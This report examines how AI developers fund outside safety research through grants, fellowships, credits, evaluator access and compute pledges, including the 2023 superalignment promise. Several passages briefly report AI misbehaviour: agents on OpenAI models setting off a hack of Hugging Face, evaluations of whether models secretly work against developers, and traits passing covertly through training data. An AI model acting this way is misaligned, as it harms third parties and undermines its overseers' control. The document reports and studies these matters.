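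The health work started first. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who leads the resilience work, mentions $100 million in life-science grants that the OpenAI Foundation announced in April. The model safety program will pay for independent testing, industry standards and basic research, according to *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, the Foundation's job advertisement for the program's founding grantmaker. The advertisement was still up in August 2026. Counting the $1 billion as a pledge to safety researchers would be a mistake.

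Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund if shareholders approve. The board could add another 2% each time the company's value rose by half above a set baseline. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reports only one commitment, $200 million to study the labor market. The fund could eventually become a major source of safety grants, but nobody has promised that it will.

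### Fellowships and credits

Developers also support individual researchers and small teams directly. In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for outside work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as a partner. The program was separate from the compute that OpenAI had promised its own safety staff that year. It included one-year fellowships of $150,000 for graduate students, half as a stipend and half for compute and other research costs. One grant, $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, in 2024, appears in the tax data that Observer used.

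Anthropic started its fellowship program in late 2024, offering 10 to 15 people a stipend of $2,100 a week each for six months, plus about $10,000 a month each for compute and other research costs. For 15 fellows, research costs would total about $900,000. Fellows mostly used openly available models and public interfaces rather than Anthropic's internal systems, and Anthropic expected them to aim for a public result such as a paper.

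One such paper is *Subliminal Learning* (2025), whose lead authors, Alex Cloud and Minh Le, were Anthropic fellows. The team gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model on those lists, and it came to prefer owls too, although the lists contained only numbers. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different starting points. A developer who checks training data for harmful content could therefore miss a trait that passes from model to model this way.

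OpenAI announced a similar fellowship in April 2026, with a stipend, compute and mentors. The first fellows are due to finish in February 2027.

The size of credit grants varies widely. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered up to $1,000 in credits for its models. That is more than enough for a study that asks a model a few thousand short questions, but it would pay for less than half of one run of the longer set of agent tests in *EarlyEval*.

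Thinking Machines Lab, a younger developer, offers much more. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) describes awards of up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for further training existing models. These credits suit the research it wants to support on open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. For example, researchers could train a model to be better at defending computer systems, then measure how much better it has also become at attacking them. Others could try to build safeguards that survive deliberate attempts to train them away. Neither experiment could be done with ordinary credits for sending questions to a finished model.

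In August 2026 OpenAI selected 14 policy projects from more than 400 proposals and promised them $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI partners with Yonsei University for advanced AI research* (2026). That averages about $71,000 in cash and at most the same in credits per project. Only some of the projects concern AI safety. Others do not, such as Yonsei University's, which will use AI to study how well South Korea's legislature oversees the government. The projects run for six months, and OpenAI expects results in 2027.

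The largest offer of credits by far is part of Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits to organizations that would use it to secure important software. It also promised $4 million in cash to open-source security groups. This is safety work in a broad sense, but most of it is not research on how AI models fail. The launch partners included Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, which have ample resources of their own. The volunteers who maintain open-source software are more like the researchers this section covers.

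The table compares the main transfers to outsiders. Funders often pay grants in stages, so an award may not have been paid in full.

| Transfer and date | Form | Pledged | Known to be awarded or paid | Who chooses recipients | Published so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, October 2023 (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, philanthropists) | Cash | Over $10 million | Over $5 million in the second round, plus an unstated first-round sum | Meridian Institute at first; Frontier Model Forum now manages the fund | Names of the second-round projects |
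| OpenAI's superalignment grants, December 2023 | Cash, partly for compute | $10 million, with Eric Schmidt | $950,000 to Berkeley in 2024; full total unclear | OpenAI | Papers by individual grantees |
| Anthropic's fellowships, late 2024 | Stipend, compute, mentoring | About $10,000 a month per fellow for research costs | Total unclear | Anthropic | Papers, including *Subliminal Learning* |
| The Alignment Project, July 2025 (AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, AWS and others) | Cash, optional compute and credits | £15 million, later £27 million | Over £27 million to over 60 projects | AISI, with outside reviewers | Names of the first 60 projects |
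| Project Glasswing, April 2026 (Anthropic) | Model credits, some cash | Up to $100 million in credits, $4 million in cash | Amount used unclear | Anthropic | Reports on software flaws |
| OpenAI's policy projects, August 2026 | Cash and model credits | $1 million in cash, up to $1 million in credits | 14 projects selected | OpenAI | Results due in 2027 |
| Tinker grants, August 2026 (Thinking Machines Lab) | Training credits | Up to $50,000 per award | Unclear | Thinking Machines Lab | Suggested research topics |
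| Nvidia's UK pledge, October 2026 | Compute | $250 million over five years | No allocation announced | Not announced | Nothing yet |

### One year of giving against one year of compute

OpenAI's giving in 2024 makes it possible to compare a company's gifts with its own spending on compute in the same year. Observer names two safety grants from OpenAI's nonprofit that year, $1 million to the AI Safety Fund and $950,000 to Berkeley. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024. The share is

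$1.95 million ÷ $7,000 million ≈ 0.03%

At that rate of spending, the two grants would have paid for about two and a half hours of OpenAI's compute. The nonprofit's tax data may not show all of OpenAI's giving, since the company can also give directly. But even if the entire $10 million of superalignment grants had come from OpenAI and been paid in 2024, that and the $1 million for the AI Safety Fund would together equal only 0.16% of the compute bill.

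Project Glasswing is larger in proportion to spending. Its $100 million in credits is roughly 0.45% of what Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in a year, at the second-quarter 2026 rate of about $22 billion. The credits cost Anthropic less than $100 million if it counts them at list price or if some go unused.

A university team can do a lot with $450,000, so gifts can be useful even when they are a small share of a company's resources. The small shares suggest that the size of the gifts depends less on what the companies can afford than on how much they want to give and how many good projects they can find.

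### Access, and what the White House Accord adds

Some outsiders receive access instead of money or compute. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators will get internal resources based on the needs of each assessment, which can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved copies of a model from different stages of training.

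Apollo will test whether models, including some that OpenAI has not released, could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyze models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings.

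Huo (2026) writes in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the employee-level access Altman had promised. An employee can investigate a concern across several systems, while an evaluator whose access is tailored to one assessment may have to request more access at each step. Still, outside researchers would need something like this arrangement to answer Apollo's question about unreleased models.

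OpenAI says the program also supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the one-page agreement has four measures. Each company is to monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team is to make sure the controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator is to assess them. A committee of independent board members is to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

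None of these measures commits a company to share compute, credits or money with outside researchers. The Western Journal, a partisan outlet, quotes much of the accord's text in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), and those passages contain no such commitment either. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

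Two clauses of the accord come close to promising resources. The signatories agreed to work with outside evaluators, who will need access and funding. But the accord doesn't specify who chooses the evaluators or what standards they apply, and it has no penalties. The companies also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices. They could use those meetings to share safety methods, but the accord doesn't require them to. For outside researchers, the accord will most likely increase demand for the few groups that can audit a frontier model, and those groups recruit from the same small pool as everyone else.

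### Exchanges between developers

Developers have also given each other access to their models, and unlike a donor, each side can ask for something in return. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own internal safety tests on each other's public models. Each gave the other API access and relaxed some of the usual external safeguards so that the tests would measure the model itself. They published their findings on the same day in August.

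OpenAI and Anthropic each found weaknesses in the other's models. When OpenAI tested the models on factual questions, Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the time when they were unsure. OpenAI's reasoning models declined far less often but made more false statements. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were much more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, such as planning an attack. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did about as well as Anthropic's models or better on many of the alignment tests.

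The exchange probably used very little compute, and neither company had to reveal its weights or training methods. Each contributed mostly staff time and a set of tests that the other had not designed its models to pass. Outside researchers have less to trade. A university group can offer a developer a new method or an embarrassing finding, but it can't offer access to a competing frontier model.

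Some of this cooperation continued despite commercial rivalry. In early August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI's technical staff of breaching its terms. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

In 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began talks on a more permanent effort, a standards body without government oversight that they hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). Its proposed name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it is modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

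According to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, SAFA would support outside testing before a model's release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, certify auditors and spell out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises. That last task could eventually cover pledges of compute, though the reported plan doesn't mention them. Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the first round of assessments, and some people in the industry worry that the standards will become a barrier to competitors.

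The founders had not agreed whether SAFA should test models itself. The US government already has a testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but some members of the working group doubted it had the resources for increasingly complex tests. If SAFA took on some of this work, its members would have to supply the models and either lend it compute or pay for some. SAFA would then be the first standing arrangement in which rival developers pooled resources to test one another's models, and they would have to decide whether university researchers could use those resources too.

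## Whether promised compute arrives

If rival developers agreed to pool resources, they would still have to deliver them. The best-documented promise of compute for safety research is a discouraging example. In July 2023, OpenAI promised its own staff a fifth of the computing power it had secured, for research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Because the promise was not made to outside researchers, the case is only indirect evidence about grants and credits, but it is one of the few in which the intended recipients have described what happened.

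### The promise

OpenAI made the promise in the post *Introducing Superalignment* (July 5, 2023), which also announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. They gave themselves four years to work out how to make superintelligent AI follow human intentions. They planned to build an AI model roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then use vast amounts of compute to have it do much of the remaining work. They would also deliberately train misaligned models to test whether their methods detected the problem. OpenAI intended to share the results widely and said that helping to make other companies' models safe was an important part of the work, so outsiders also had a stake in the promise.

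OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. "To date" appears to fix the amount at a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, regardless of later purchases. Other descriptions soon omitted this limit. Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The South China Morning Post left out "to date", so its version could include later purchases, and Quartz later shortened the promise to 20% of OpenAI's computing power.

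### What the team received

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 and reassigned the remaining members. A few days later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* what half a dozen people familiar with the team's work had told Fortune.

According to these sources, the team got its chips through OpenAI's regular compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Its allocation never came close to 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra chips, known as "flex" compute, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and others took part in the decisions. The team still published some research, including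 a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. One source said the shortage had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas.

The sources disagreed about when the chip shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired Sam Altman, who soon returned as chief executive. Sutskever never went back to work, so the team lost its only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. Both accounts could be true, and in both the team had to compete for chips every quarter despite the public promise.

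Kahn's sources were all anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in OpenAI, and the company did not respond to questions. After resigning, Leike complained publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", but he gave no percentage. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that they were grateful for Leike's work and argued for testing models under development rather than working out theoretically how to make later ones safe. If they already held that view in 2023, it may help explain the refusals, since the team existed to prepare for later models.

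The evidence that OpenAI refused the team compute is fairly strong, but the exact share the team received is much less certain. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, a short summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts it at 1% to 2% of compute, which fits what Fortune's sources said. But the summary does not specify whether this is a percentage of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 or of the larger amount it had later, so the figure is only a rough guide.

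### Which work counted

In the summer of 2024 OpenAI described the promise differently, telling a group of US senators in a letter that it had committed at least 20% of its secured compute to AI safety "over a multi-year period". It said the promise had always covered safety efforts across the company, not just one team, and that it was still keeping the promise. Altman reaffirmed the pledge at about the same time. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported his pledge as at least 20% of the company's computing resources, also without the 2023 limit.

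The original post partly supports OpenAI's account. OpenAI wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute", so alignment work outside the new team could count. But in the summary at the top, OpenAI introduced the team and promised the compute "to this effort" in the same sentence, which most readers would take to mean the team. OpenAI also treated the alignment of superintelligent systems as separate from its existing work on misuse, bias and the safety of products such as ChatGPT. Its letter to the senators seems to count all of that existing work toward the pledge.

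The difference could be large. Suppose a company had 100 machines and used two for the new team, three for other research on superintelligent systems, and 15 to make its current products safer. It would have reached 20% under the letter's definition and 5% under the post's, and the team would have received 2%.

OpenAI also had fewer people to do the research by then. Fortune (2024) reported in August that only about 16 remained of some 30 staff who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Staff numbers don't show how much compute the researchers used, but a safety program can do little with chips if it lacks researchers.

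### What the 20% was a share of

One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never settled how to calculate the 20%. The team didn't know whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

Suppose a company has 100 identical machines when it promises 20% of its compute to safety research, and the number doubles each year, to 200, 400 and then 800. One machine running for a year is one machine-year, so the company has 1,500 machine-years to use over four years. The table shows how much safety researchers would get under four readings of "20%".

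| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total machine-years | Share of all compute over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the growing total | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 | 20% |
| 20% of the original 100 machines, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| 5% of the original 100 machines, every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 1% of the original 100 for three years, then 17% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 1.3% |

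Researchers would get 15 times as much compute under the most generous reading as under the least generous ones. "Secured" is also ambiguous, because it could include machines that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. The starting number would then be higher than the number running in July 2023.

Actual growth has been faster than doubling. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that compute spending grows about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. If the number of machines tripled each year, the company would have 2,700 in the fourth year, and 20 machines would be only 0.7% of the total. It could give researchers nothing for three years and still deliver all 80 machine-years in the fourth, using about 3% of its machines.

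That means the company loses very little by delivering late. Late compute is worth less to the researchers, who may have left by then or dropped the projects that needed the chips. Safety knowledge gained early can also reduce risk for longer, as in Gan's model.

The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep the promise if the promise allows most of the compute to come at the end. On that reading, the reported 1% to 2% would even be on schedule. But nobody who joined the team in 2023 would have understood the promise to let OpenAI disband the team after ten months and supply the chips later to someone else. To avoid this argument, a company could promise a named group a fixed number of chip-hours on a specific type of chip by set dates.

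### How far this applies to outside researchers

Outside researchers are in a weaker position to complain than OpenAI's team was. Its members knew how the company budgeted its chips, had a leader who sat on the company's board, and could attract attention by resigning. A university group sees only its own allocation and may want another grant from the same company. If the company lent it 50 chips instead of the promised 100, or kept interrupting its jobs to make room for a training run, the public might never hear about it.

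A university may hold a signed grant agreement that specifies an amount, a period and a payment schedule. A company can usually change an internal team's budget without asking anyone outside, but breaking a grant agreement may lead to a legal claim or at least a dispute with the university's lawyers. The protection depends on the terms, because an agreement can also let the donor cancel. A cash grant is safest, since a later chip shortage cannot affect money already paid. Time on the developer's own machines is much less secure, because the developer's other teams want to use them too.

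OpenAI's case is therefore most relevant to very large promises that a company states as a percentage and has to meet from its own chips. It has little relevance to The Alignment Project, which pays fixed grants through a government institute. Nvidia's British pledge falls in between, because researchers won't compete with a developer's training runs for the pledged cloud machines, but they have no fixed amounts to hold Nvidia to.

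A fifth of a developer's compute is also much harder to give up than a $1 million grant, so a company might keep all its small promises and break a large one. One case can't show how often pledges fail. Journalists write about a broken promise when prominent researchers resign over it, but rarely about a grant that arrives on time. The case does show that a public promise from a company's leaders may not be enough to get researchers their compute when other teams want it.

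### What developers now measure

OpenAI's more recent statements about its compute don't show whether it is keeping the 2023 promise. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said that long-term, foundational research "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment", according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). That research could include much work on making models more capable, and Chen gave no figure for safety.

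Another 20% figure appeared in August 2026, when OpenAI announced new safety monitoring that adds about that much compute, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. This overhead is a percentage of the compute used by the monitored work, not of all the company's compute. If a job takes 100 chip-hours, monitoring adds about 20, which is a sixth of the new total of 120. If the monitoring covered only 30 of every 100 chip-hours the company used, it would add six, or less than 6% of the new total. Monitoring can stop a model from doing harm, but running a monitor is not research on how to align a superintelligent system, so without further argument this 20% shouldn't count as delivery of the earlier 20%.

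Anthropic has published an estimate that about 6% of the compute it actually used for AI research and development from July 13 to 20, 2026, went to safety. Soni reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, that the safety share was 12% within research carried out by AI itself. Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה*, an Israeli newspaper report, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* explain the two numbers the same way.

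Other reports confused Anthropic's 6% and 12% figures. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, published by Bloomberg, said that between 6% and 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to safety monitoring, depending on the type of research. But the 6% covers all of the research and the 12% covers one part of it, so they are not the ends of a range. Both figures also exclude the compute that serves customers, and they cover safety work in general, not only monitoring. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) described the 12% as the share of research compute that AI-driven work used, which is probably a mistake because three reports contradict it.

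If AI-led research used a quarter of Anthropic's research compute and 12% of that went to safety, then 4% of the other three quarters must have gone to safety for the overall share to be 6%. AI-led research can't have used more than half of the research compute, because its safety work alone would then have used more than 6% of the total.

The 6% figure is also a smaller share of Anthropic's total compute. If research used half of the company's chips, safety research used 3% of them. That could still be more than OpenAI's 2023 promise now requires. In the example where a company triples its machines each year, 20% of the original machines is 0.7% of the total by the fourth year. A developer that used 6% of its research compute for safety would exceed that share as long as research used more than about an eighth of its machines.

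Anthropic considers its estimate conservative because when compute advanced safety and capabilities equally, it counted that compute as capability work. According to Business Today, it also warned that compute is an imperfect measure of effort, since some safety research depends more on people than on chips. But Anthropic did the labeling itself, and a large safety experiment running during the sample week, or ending just before it, could have changed the estimate considerably.

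### How an outsider could check the figures

The job logs that Larsen and Dean propose could make such figures checkable. Each research job's entry would record the chip-hours, chip type, dates, person responsible, code and datasets. It would also link to any agent that started the job and to any jobs or agents that the job started. These links matter because AI agents now launch many experiments themselves. An auditor could follow them from a safety project to a training run that one of its agents started, and check whether that run was also safety work.

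The company would then convert hours on different chips into one unit, such as hours on an H100, a common Nvidia data-center chip. Otherwise it could make a safety team's share look larger by giving the team old machines. If the team had 10% of the chip-hours but its chips were a third as fast as everyone else's, it would have about 3.6% of the computing power.

The records also have to account for idle chips. A company with 10,000 identical chips has 1.68 million chip-hours in a week. If its logs cover only 1.56 million, the remaining 7% should be hours when chips were spare, under repair or new and not yet in use. An auditor who knows how many chips the company has can look for such a gap without reading any research.

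Classifying the research is harder. Larsen and Dean count a job as capability work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Their rule is stricter than Anthropic's, so it would probably lower Anthropic's 6%. It could also exclude much of what OpenAI's disbanded team meant to do, because a model that can do alignment research could probably help with other AI research. A company might keep a promise about safety research in good faith and still report a very small share under this rule. The rule suits Larsen and Dean's aim of limiting capability research, but an auditor checking a safety pledge would need to use the pledge's own definition.

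Even after classifying its jobs, the company can report any of several accurate percentages. In Larsen and Dean's example, research outside the capability category takes 4% of all compute but 5.9% of research compute. Classifiers that check for misuse take another 4% of all compute, and including them brings the safety total to 8%. If the company published the whole breakdown, readers could calculate each of these figures.

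They suggest a report every two weeks, which would show whether a single week was typical. Each report would explain the method, estimate the error, list any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capability category. The company would choose these projects at random, with larger ones more likely to appear. If a tenth of the compute reported outside the capability category had really gone to capability work, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabeled project about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). If only 2% had, the chance would fall to about 45%. A reader would still have to recognize the mislabeled project from its description.

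An outside auditor would verify each report. Larsen and Dean also want companies to face consequences for false figures. They would first include the reports in the safety frameworks that large developers must publish under California's SB 53, and later move them to financial disclosures or another channel with real liability. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check the numbers more carefully.

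Outside checks today depend much more on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which relied on the missing evidence. An auditor of compute records might have to work in a similar way, because project descriptions can reveal what a company plans to build. Totals reveal less, so companies have a weaker case for keeping them secret.

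Compute that a company gives to outsiders would be easier to check than its internal safety share, because an auditor would only need to count the chip-hours run under the recipient's account, without deciding what counts as safety research. That count should match the recipient's own record of its jobs. A company that promised a university 100,000 H100-hours over a year could report each quarter how many it had made available and how many the university had used. Anyone could then see whether a shortfall arose because the company was slow to provide the hours or because the university used few of them.

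## Why developers give and what they ask in return

A company can deliver all the compute it promised and still limit what researchers do with it. It may choose the topic, ask to approve the paper before publication, or leave the recipient unsure about next year's support. The company's motives help predict these conditions.

### Six motives and what each predicts

*Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) summarizes the three ways economists usually explain corporate giving. Giving may raise profits, for example by attracting customers and staff. The company may be giving on behalf of customers, employees or investors, who accept higher prices, lower pay or lower returns because they want the company to do some good. Or its managers may be spending shareholders' money on causes they personally care about.

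AI developers and chip makers may have any of six more specific motives. A company may worry about the risks of AI or want to use the findings. It may also hope to recruit researchers, improve its reputation, avoid regulation, or win users for its own models or chips. For each motive, the table lists what one would expect from a company with only that motive. The entries are guesses based on ordinary incentives.

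| Motive | Timing | Form | Conditions | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern about risk | When the company learns of a danger, whether or not the public knows | Whatever researchers lack most | Few, apart from protecting dangerous details | Unnecessary |
| Use of the findings | When its own staff need help | Access to its models, plus staff time | Topics close to its own problems, early sight of results | Low |
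| Recruitment | Regular cohorts | Stipends and mentors for individuals | Company picks the people and lets them publish | High among researchers |
| Reputation | After bad news or before a share sale | Large headline sums | Control over embarrassing findings | As high as possible |
| Avoiding regulation | While lawmakers are deciding | Gifts to governments' programs or to groups that officials trust | Topics that suit the company | High for the gift, low for any link to policy advice |
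| Winning users | When chips are idle or a product is new | Credits for its own products | Use on its own service, with an expiry date | High among likely customers |

Anthropic's fellowships look like recruitment, since the company picks individuals, pays them a stipend and gives them mentors. But a company worried about risk would also want more trained safety researchers, and might set up the same program.

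OpenAI's agreement with Goodfire, an outside evaluator that will mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers, fits the second row. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz says the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down.

Companies sometimes state several motives. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says that outside tests protect against blind spots, a benefit that comes from the findings, and that it wants to build trust in its own evaluations and safeguards, which would help its reputation.

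The publicity column is hard to test because secret gifts don't appear in any record. Epoch AI did not disclose OpenAI's support for FrontierMath, its test of advanced mathematics, until December 2024, and the delay led to accusations of impropriety, according to *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025). A company that mainly wanted good publicity would probably have announced the funding itself. But FrontierMath measures ability, not safety, and a single case is little evidence of how often developers fund work quietly.

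### What timing can and cannot show

Several recent offers came at difficult moments for the companies. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models set off a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Amodei and Altman promised outside evaluators employee-level access, and developers signed the White House accord. Nvidia's pledge to Britain, Anthropic's terms for evaluators and its plan for a public benefit fund came within five days of one another in October. OpenAI announced its evaluator agreements in November, the same week California sued it, citing 80 incidents that the state said showed a loss of control. ITPro took OpenAI's reference to the accord as an admission that political pressure had forced it to act, although OpenAI wrote only that the work supported its commitments under the accord.

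The timing of the companies' offers is only weak evidence that they acted because they were under pressure. An incident like the Hugging Face hack also gives a company new evidence that its models are dangerous, so a company that cared only about risk would act at the same time. For example, say an observer initially considers concern and pressure equally likely to be the main motive, and thinks a concerned company has a 70% chance of offering deeper access within four months of such an incident, compared with 80% for a pressured one. An offer in that period would raise the probability that pressure was the main motive only from 50% to 53% (0.8 ÷ 1.5).

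Developers began letting outside evaluators in before the incidents, so the incidents can't explain why they started. The evaluation nonprofit METR lists a review of an Anthropic risk report in October 2025 and a three-week test of Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026. It also published recommendations in October 2025 on OpenAI's tests of its open-weight models. Anthropic has been building its system of outside evaluators since 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The incidents may well explain why the access became so much deeper in the autumn.

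Developers' later behavior will also help show why they give. If pressure is the main reason, their offers should shrink once journalists and lawmakers lose interest. A company acting from concern about safety should keep its offers going at least until the research stops being useful.

### Anthropic's public benefit fund

A pledge made around the time of a share offering is similarly hard to interpret. The offering gives the company a reason to look generous, but it also makes the company's shares much easier to sell, so a sincere donor might give at the same time.

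Anthropic announced on October 18, 2026 that it would put 5% of its shares into the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. It was then preparing to go public, possibly as early as the following month. An Associated Press story on the Boston 25 News site put its valuation earlier in the year at close to $1 trillion, which would make 5% worth about $50 billion, or 200 times Nvidia's pledge to Britain. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, noted that an early announcement lets investors "know what they're buying". This is a good reason to announce the fund before the sale, whatever the motive for creating it.

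The fund's legal form is better evidence of Anthropic's motives than its date. Anthropic plans to set it up as a wholly owned limited liability company. A US charitable foundation has to distribute at least 5% of its endowment, but the company would have no such minimum and would have to disclose less. It could also pay individuals directly, which a charity could not do in the same way. Anthropic can claim a tax deduction only when it moves shares to a public charity, so a quick tax saving is an unlikely motive.

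Anthropic keeps control of the money and hasn't yet explained how the fund will choose recipients. That would suit a company that cared about its reputation and wanted to keep its options open, but it would equally suit one that sincerely expected AI to cause problems nobody can foresee, which is close to Anthropic's own explanation. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, described the announcement as "an intention to do things in the future rather than an act now".

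Anthropic's new public benefit fund will not pay for lobbying or political giving, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. Anthropic has also said that about 20% of its shares will go to public purposes. According to the article, that figure includes the founders' promise to donate 80% of their own equity and a program that matches employees' donations. None of it is specifically for safety research.

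### What a credit costs the giver

The form of a gift is usually better evidence of motive than its date, because a usage credit can cost the giver much less than a cash grant of the same face value.

In an invented example, a developer gives a university group $100,000 in credits at list price, and the group uses $60,000 of them before the rest expire. Answering the group's requests costs the developer 30 cents per dollar of list price, or $18,000. Without the gift, the group would have bought $10,000 of the same service, and the developer would have made $7,000 on the sale. The gift therefore costs the developer $25,000, a quarter of its face value.

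If the developer had no spare chips, each donated request would displace one from a paying customer, and the cost would rise to $60,000. But credits can bring in business. If the group gets used to the model and later spends $30,000 a year on it from other grants, the developer makes $21,000 a year and recovers most of the $25,000 in the first year.

Developers don't publish the cost of answering a request, so outsiders can't do this calculation with real figures. But some customers pay less than list price. In October 2026, Anthropic agreed to give US government bodies 40% off several products, including the service that lets programs send requests to its models. One of those bodies would pay $60 for usage that Anthropic would count as $100 in a credit pledge at list price.

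Some of Anthropic's free offers look much like free trials. Anthropic has offered 10,000 scientists free use of Claude for up to a year. The head of a lab qualifies for a team subscription and can add the rest of the group in free standard seats or premium ones at $15 a month. When the free period ends, a lab that has come to rely on Claude has to pay or change how it works. Anthropic's Claude Corps program gives at least 400 nonprofits free credits and a $10,000 grant each, as Fortune (2026) reported. The grants total at least $4 million. Neither program is for safety research, but in both, Anthropic uses credits to reach potential customers.

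Credits for safety research can serve the same purpose and still be what the research needs. A researcher who wants to know how Claude behaves over a long task has to run Claude, and would spend a cash grant on running it anyway. The donor's motive matters more when its product doesn't meet the need, as when a theorist needs a salary but gets credits.

The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's grant to The Alignment Project. The grant is in cash, much of it pays for theory, and recipients don't have to use OpenAI's models, so OpenAI probably didn't make it to win users.

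### Evidence from other industries

Nobody has studied AI developers' gifts systematically. The best evidence on whether companies use charity to influence government comes from two studies of large American companies.

Bertrand and colleagues used the tax returns of 324 corporate foundations from 1998 to 2014. For each company and each member of the House of Representatives, they counted the issues the company lobbied on that the member's committees also handled. This number changes when a member switches committees or when the company lobbies on something new. They could therefore compare one foundation's gifts to the same district at different times, which rules out explanations such as a company always favoring the district where it has its headquarters.

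Corporate foundations gave more to charities in a congressional district when its representative became more important to their companies. When a representative left Congress, giving to the district fell and later recovered. In a separate comparison, nonprofits with a politician on the board were more than four times as likely to receive a corporate grant as others of similar size in the same field and state.

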